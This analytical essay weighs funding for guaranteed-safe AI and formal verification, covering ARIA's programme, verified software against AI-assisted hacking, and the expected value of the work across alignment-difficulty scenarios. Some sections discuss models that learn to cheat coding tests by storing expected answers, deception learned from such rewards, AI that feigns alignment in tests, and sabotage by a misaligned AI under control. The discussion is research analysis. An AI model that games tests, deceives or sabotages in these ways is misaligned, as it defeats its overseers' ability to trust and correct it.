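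The practical applications changed next. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes nine teams working on safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings. ARIA explains on its programme page, where it says why it dropped the second round, that the projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of supplying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

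In 2026 Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years as director, and stayed on as technical adviser (ARIA, 2026). Ammann had been its technical specialist since before it began. Dalrymple had become more confident that current models were on track to become good, but ARIA said it changed course because of the speed of AI progress.

Ammann's thesis followed in May 2026. Agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely by then, so the thesis shifted focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. That month, ARIA offered £20 million for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. It has since put £22 million into eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

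Under ARIA's call for proposals, each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team spends a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. The red team looks for attacks that the specification left out. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Verified software against AI-assisted attack

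In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. A month later, some security professionals thought the reaction was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. On about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits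 for using its models, so extra searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to patch vulnerabilities much faster. Hospitals will find this difficult. CyberScoop quotes Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the US health department, as saying that health care takes up to 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and two models have since exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, capabilities would increase about elevenfold in 491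 days.

A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone looks for them. In its call, ARIA restricts its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which exploit the behaviour of code, and excludes phishing, other ways of manipulating people, and tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, and concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide.

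That figure assumes that the defence stops every such attack and that no attacker switches to another method. A more cautious estimate is

share of damage prevented = s × c × (1 − d),

where s is the share of damage that comes from pure cyber attacks, c is the fraction of that damage that verified software would block, and d is the fraction that attackers would then cause in some other way, such as by tricking an employee. If s is 35%, and c and d have invented values of 20% and 50%, verified software prevents 3.5% of the damage. The call cites an estimate of £5 trillion for the annual cost of cybercrime, so this would still be worth £175 billion a year.

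Somebody has to produce the software first. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the practical obstacles, infers from limited data that the effort of proof grows with the square of a program's length. With the seL4 microkernel as the reference, a program of n lines would take

20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

By this formula, a hundredfold speed-up from AI lets engineers verify programs only ten times as long. The essay sets the upper limit for a major project at 7,500 person-years, an old estimate of the effort needed to write the Linux kernel. That would be enough to verify about 190,000 lines without AI and 1.9 million with the speed-up, compared with the about 40 million lines Linux has now.

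The essay gave a speed-up of three to ten times as the most plausible outcome over the following few years. AI has already sped up mathematics by much more than that, as the Fermat project showed. Ordinary software is messier, but the essay's range is probably too low now.

Small components that many programs use are the best early targets. One is zlib, a compression library of about 55,000 lines found in almost every computer. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how a team of Lean developers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This theorem doesn't cover a corrupt file sent by an attacker, and people running the old zlib are no safer until they install a verified replacement.

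### Old systems and cheaper defences

Getting verified software adopted may be harder than proving it correct. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but far more developers still use the unverified OpenSSL, and switching would mean rewriting their applications. Many banks and government departments rely on COBOL, an old programming language with so many variants that a mathematical description from the 1990s covered only 40% of it. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro concedes that the move to provably safe technology "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

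Ammann's answer is to fit verified components around old systems. A hospital could put a verified firewall in front of an old scanner without changing the scanner. This is a good way to block connections that should never reach the scanner, but it is less effective when an attack arrives inside a file the scanner has to accept.

Verification also competes with cheaper defences. AI tools in a DARPA contest found and patched vulnerabilities for an average of $152 each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. They also found 18 real, previously unknown vulnerabilities and patched 11 of them. AI testing has exposed more than 1,300 flaws in 18 UK government departments (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). Memory errors cause about 70% of security vulnerabilities, and engineers can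 prevent most of these errors by rewriting a program in Rust, without proving anything else about it.

These methods have limits. After patching 1,300 flaws, a government still doesn't know how many are left, and a program in Rust can still let the wrong person log in. But the methods are available now and work on large programs, so the extra work of a full proof is easiest to justify for a small component that thousands of other systems depend on.

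### Proof checkers as training signals

AI companies train models to program partly by rewarding code that passes tests, and models can learn to cheat. Suppose a model has to write a program that calculates the safe load for a power line, and developers test the program on 50 examples. The model can get full marks by writing a program that only stores the 50 answers. If the reward instead requires a proof that the program is right for every possible line, the model gets nothing for storing the answers.

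Dalrymple hoped that companies would train their models on ARIA's tools and worked examples, which ARIA plans to publish freely, so that the next generation of models would be better at using those tools to verify software. Models had a lot of room to improve in 2025, when off-the-shelf ones could produce verified programs for 82% of a benchmark's tasks in the language Dafny but only 27% in Lean.

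The benefit could extend to alignment. Dalrymple blames some of the deception in current models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. If he is right, a reward that is harder to cheat would remove one source of that deception.

A model can still cheat a proof checker if the specification is weak. For example, GPT-4's faulty list specification would reward a program that always returned an empty list. A model trained on thousands of flawed specifications might become very good at finding such gaps, which is the skill a grid operator has most reason to fear. Developers would therefore have to audit their training specifications. They would also need other rewards for much of what a chatbot does.

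### Safe automation in regulated industries

A grid operator may trust an AI completely and still have to convince a regulator. The regulator can't observe the AI's values, and building a long enough clean record could take decades. With a proof, the regulator can instead examine the specification and the world model.

According to Ammann's thesis, AI with such guarantees could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year in grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design. That figure is the potential ARIA looks for in applications, not a measured saving.

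The AI could recommend a schedule for the power stations, along with a certificate, and leave the decision to an engineer. The engineer wouldn't need to recalculate the load on every line, but would still have to judge whether the forecast of demand made sense. The certificate would be useful even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because the engineer could approve a good schedule sooner.

A certificate saves little time if the regulator repeats all the old checks or can't tell whether the proof matches the installed system. Regulators may also accept ordinary trials where mistakes do little harm and are easy to measure, in which case a proof would add work for little benefit.

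### Whether companies would do the work anyway

ARIA's decision to stop funding machine learning supports the objection that companies would do this research without public money. ARIA stopped because it expected AI to gain the needed abilities anyway, and in 2026 AI systems from private companies proved some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. Amazon verified the component that isolates its cloud customers from one another, which it had a clear commercial reason to do.

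Amazon is unusual, however. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) observes that few technology companies actively use verification in development, apart from MongoDB and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Part of the reason is that a company that verified a free library such as zlib would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with all the library's users, including competitors. AI lowers the cost, but companies still have a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

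Other public money may not fill the gap. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK government announced £130 million for AI cyber defence in October 2026. That is about six times the funding for ARIA's eight projects, but cyber defence includes much besides formal proof, and finding and patching flaws gives quicker results.

Another objection is that better provers make AI more capable in general. ARIA wants AI companies to use its toolkit to advance formal reasoning. It also funds Metron, a set of benchmarks from the research company Galois meant to show where AI fails at reasoning about code. Developers can use the results to improve their models. An AI that is better at mathematics may also be better at finding weaknesses in the cryptography that verified software relies on.

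The two objections weaken each other. ARIA's work on provers adds little danger and little benefit if companies will build better provers anyway, and more of both if it greatly speeds up their progress. The case for public funding is therefore strongest for work that companies neglect and that adds little to AI's general abilities, such as helping people review specifications, verifying free software libraries and getting hospitals to install the results.

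### How the benefits vary with difficulty

The table uses Martin's scale, on which training with feedback is enough at levels 1 to 3, and better oversight or interpretability is enough at levels 4 to 6.

| Benefit | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Protects against people who misuse AI | Also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to break into other computers |
| Proof checkers in training | Make AI-written code more reliable | May also remove some rewards for deception |
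| Automation in regulated industries | Catches honest mistakes and gives regulators evidence | Also catches harmful proposals that oversight missed |
| Gatekeepers for general-purpose AI | Guard mainly against mistakes and misuse | Also provide a fallback if oversight fails |

If alignment is easy, gatekeepers for general-purpose AI lose much of their purpose, but verified software keeps nearly all of its value. It protects against hackers, and a hacker's AI is most useful to the hacker when it reliably follows instructions.

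Easy alignment would speed up work on verified software, because engineers could rely more on AI to help draft and review specifications. Ammann accepts that the value of this help depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, people will have to write and check more of the specifications themselves, while misaligned AI adds to the attacks the software must withstand.

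## How much research effort the approach merits

A funder with £10 million for AI safety has to choose between guaranteed-safe AI and other research without knowing how hard alignment will be. The funder can still compare the options by estimating how much each would reduce the risk at different levels of difficulty, then weighting each estimate by how likely that difficulty is:

value of one more unit of work = sum over all worlds of (credence in the world × risk reduced in that world).

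A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Alignment difficulty is at levels 1 to 3 of Martin's scale in an easy world, 4 to 7 in an intermediate world, and 8 or above in a hard world.

### A worked example

The invented figures below show how much one more unit of work would reduce the risk, in arbitrary units. The rival agenda could be scalable oversight, which would help a great deal if alignment is moderately hard but very little if it is harder.

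| World | Formal methods | Rival agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.05 |

An optimist with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would value another unit of formal methods at

(0.4 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.34.

The same sum for the rival comes to 0.37. Funders with other credences get different answers:

| Funder | Credences (easy, intermediate, hard) | Formal methods | Rival agenda |
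|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Pessimist | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.285 |

The optimist should choose the rival, but only because it does better in the intermediate world. Formal methods do better in the easy world, since verified software still keeps out hackers, so someone certain that alignment was easy should choose them, as should the pessimist.

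The pessimist's choice depends on the figure of 0.3 for formal methods in hard worlds. That figure is probably too high, because a gatekeeper would help in those worlds only with weaker AIs. If it were 0.1, the pessimist's total for formal methods would fall to 0.24, and the rival would have the higher total. Pessimism about alignment therefore supports the approach only if some of its safeguards still work in hard worlds.

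Finding out how hard alignment is would also be valuable. If the optimist could learn the difficulty and then choose the better agenda, the expected value of a unit would rise from 0.37 to 0.46.

### Why diminishing returns favour a mixture

The argument so far implies that the optimist and the pessimist should each spend everything on one agenda. Diminishing returns justify splitting the money between agendas, though uncertainty about difficulty alone does not. Researchers usually start with the most promising projects, so later money achieves less.

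Suppose each unit spent on an agenda lowers the value of the next unit spent on it by 10%. After the optimist spends one unit on the rival, another unit there is worth 0.333, which is less than the 0.34 available from formal methods. The second unit should therefore go to formal methods, and the two agendas alternate from then on. Ten units split equally are worth 2.91, compared with 2.41 if all ten go to the rival. The pessimist should also mix, giving the first two units to formal methods and the third to the rival.

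Other funders' spending matters for the same reason. If they had already put ten more units into the rival, the next unit spent there would be worth only about 0.13 to the optimist, who should then put the next ten into formal methods.

### What researchers believe about the difficulty

Researchers rarely publish their credences in the form that this calculation needs. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* comes fairly close, with separate probabilities that three problems would prove catastrophic:

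- Training an AI to predict text produces a misaligned AI by itself: 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024.
- Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character that the AI had learned to imitate: 10–15%.
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world, such as running a company, produces an AI that seeks power: 20–25%.

Hubinger gave the second and third figures in early 2024 and hasn't published new ones, but still considers the third problem the most worrying. If the three problems were independent, the chance of at least one proving catastrophic would be between 29% and 39%. A problem can be catastrophic without being very hard to solve, so this range isn't the probability of hard worlds. It also leaves out the difficulty of supervising an AI smarter than its overseers.

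*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from March 2026, measures Olah's spectrum in person-years. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that the Apollo programme and the rocketry behind it took more than three million. Alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far, with a central estimate of about 10,000, and its rough guess is that the work is 10–20% done. On the central estimate, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, more than steam engine safety and far less than Apollo, as the essay concludes.

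These numbers are very rough. Language models produced most of the estimates, and the share of the work already done is a guess. The method also assumes that more people would bring a solution closer, which may not always be true. P versus NP, for example, has had only a few thousand person-years of work, and it remains open because it seems to need new ideas that few people can look for.

Someone who accepts the essay's conclusion should put most of their credence on intermediate worlds. With a credence of 0.7 on those and 0.15 on each of the other two cases, the rival agenda in the example is worth 0.58 and formal methods 0.43.

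Figures for the total risk are less useful for this decision. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Dalrymple's estimate of 5 to 8% is almost the same, but it came from a much more optimistic view of current models. Greenblatt calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try", which is a reason to spend much more.

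Worlds where alignment is easy aren't necessarily safe either. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if alignment is no harder than building a steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that humanity would probably still die unless governments and AI developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. If that is right, much risk remains even when alignment is easy, but political work might reduce it more than either research agenda.

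### What the field spends

ARIA's £59 million covers a programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, or about £17 million a year. According to Ammann's thesis, by May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools and had only some of the money for applications left.

The size of ARIA's awards shows how its priorities have changed. Its call for theory offered up to £3.5 million in the first year, shared among 10 to 16 projects on the mathematics of world models and specifications. In 2026 a single team building verified software could receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA* (2026).

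Philanthropic spending on AI safety is much larger and growing quickly. The table gives estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
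| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | About 32 | 138 |
| Total | About 566 | About 1,850 |

The total counts some grants twice and includes Coefficient Giving's figure for 2026, which covers catastrophic risks in general. The total also leaves out government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own research. Even so, ARIA's annual spending on guaranteed-safe AI is only about 1% of the total.

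A few other funders have shown some interest in formal work. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists safety specifications for AI and controls built into hardware among his priorities. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation advertised for a director of formal methods, but by November it had taken the advertisement down, perhaps because it had filled the job or dropped it. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents, which may or may not include formal methods.

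The AI safety field is still small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It lists only one organisation, ARIA, under "provably safe AI" and counts it as one person.

That figure greatly understates the work because it leaves out the teams ARIA funds. If each person costs £150,000 a year, £17 million a year would support about 110 people. McAleese's other figures may also be too low. One reader suggested, based on how much he had revised his estimates for earlier years, that he was still missing a third to a half of the field.

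Guaranteed-safe AI may soon find it easier to get money than qualified researchers. TNW reports a projection that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy, enough to give away $37 billion a year. Only part of that would go to AI safety, and the total depends on the value of the companies whose products the research is meant to make safe. But if even a small fraction arrives, the main question will be whether enough qualified people want to work on the approach. ARIA already warns applicants that it expects to fund only a few projects and may choose none in a given round.

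### The arguments over its share

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted formal work to get substantially more money and attention, but as part of a portfolio. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the same position, claiming that the approach is worth serious investment but not that it will definitely succeed. Both call for an "anytime" portfolio, named after computer programs that can be stopped at any moment and still give their best answer so far. Since nobody knows when AI will become too dangerous for today's tests, funders should support tests that developers can use now as well as proofs that may take years.

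This is a good argument for including formal work, but the same uncertainty about timing lowers its value. If a project has a 40% chance of finishing before it is needed, its expected benefit falls by 60%. Projects that produce something useful along the way, such as a verified firewall, lose less of their expected benefit.

Chris Olah's rule is more useful for deciding what to fund. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* reports his view that people should promote any method beyond the "present margin of safety research". A method qualifies if nobody would otherwise work on it and it would reduce the risk in at least some scenarios. People who disagree about how difficult alignment is can then support the same project, because they don't have to agree on which scenario is likely.

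The rule is too permissive on its own, because a method that helps in one world can do harm in another. Martin notes that a technique too weak to solve alignment can still make AI more capable and hide its faults. The calculation can include this harm as a negative number. If overconfidence in formal methods added 0.1 to the risk in hard worlds, the pessimist would value the methods at only 0.14. Olah's rule also doesn't determine how much money a qualifying method should get.

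In the talk that recommended threat modelling instead, Hatfield-Dodds still called formal verification an important part of the portfolio, so the disagreement is mainly about how large a part it should be and about exaggerated claims. Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that developers could avoid the danger by building AI that only produces tools, because someone would soon ask the tool for the best action to take and connect its answers to a robot, which would make the tool an agent.

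Hubinger's research priorities are a more serious challenge. Hubinger lists nine kinds of research needed for the hard parts of alignment, including interpretability, scalable oversight and the science of how training generalises, but not formal verification. The closest to it is control, which aims to get useful research from an AI that may be misaligned while making sabotage as difficult as possible. Hubinger treats control as a second line of defence that buys time.

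Hubinger's case for interpretability is that a more capable AI can act aligned more convincingly in tests, but may not be any better at keeping the pretence out of its thoughts. If so, interpretability could make AIs trustworthy for work that nobody can specify. This is a strong reason to fund interpretability more than guaranteed-safe AI, but a weaker reason to give guaranteed-safe AI almost nothing, because interpretability fails at level 7, where a gatekeeper may still work.

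Hubinger also wants more work on model organisms, which are AIs that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. Studying them could show how hard alignment is before developers have to rely on the answer. In the example, this knowledge was worth about a quarter more per unit to the optimist, so some of this research should probably come before a very large commitment to either agenda.

### Proof tools, specifications and world models

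Companies will probably go on improving AI provers anyway, so much of the research on them fails Olah's condition that nobody would otherwise do the work. A funder can allow for this by multiplying the value of a project by the chance that nobody else would do it. If that chance is 10% for a better prover worth 0.34, the grant is worth 0.034. If it is 70% for a project on specifications worth half as much, or 0.17, the grant is worth about 0.12.

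Specifications are also more often the weak point. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, where stating the requirement is the hard part, raising the reliability of proofs by ten percentage points, to certainty, would increase the chance that the check works only from 8.1% to 9%. Raising the chance of an adequate specification by the same amount would increase it to 13.5%.

Besides provers, ARIA's budget for "tooling" covers other tools described in Ammann's thesis. One is a common mathematical language for world models, so that engineers could combine a model of a power line with a model of the software that controls it. Others would help people identify unstated requirements, find hidden assumptions and follow the work of many AI agents. Companies have less reason to pay for some of this work, especially methods for letting the public decide which risks to accept. Once the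 programme ends, somebody else will have to pay to maintain and extend the results.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that about two-thirds of the work on making steam engines safe was boiler inspection, and only a small fraction was the science of heat. Guaranteed-safe AI may likewise need many more people to inspect specifications and compare world models with real equipment than to invent new kinds of proof. AI can do some of this work, but people have to do enough of it themselves to know whether they can rely on the result.

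A reasonable target would be about 5% of philanthropic spending on AI safety, or roughly $90 million a year at 2026's expected level. That is about four times ARIA's current rate, and most of it should go to specifications, world models and the people who review them. The 5% is a judgement and doesn't follow from the calculation. I chose it because this work gets little money now and nobody has yet shown that an AI can run a large physical system within a proven limit on risk. If a grid operator achieved that at an acceptable cost, funders would have good reason to spend much more. If reviewers kept missing serious gaps in specifications even with AI to help them, the money would be better spent on verified software and other approaches to AI safety.
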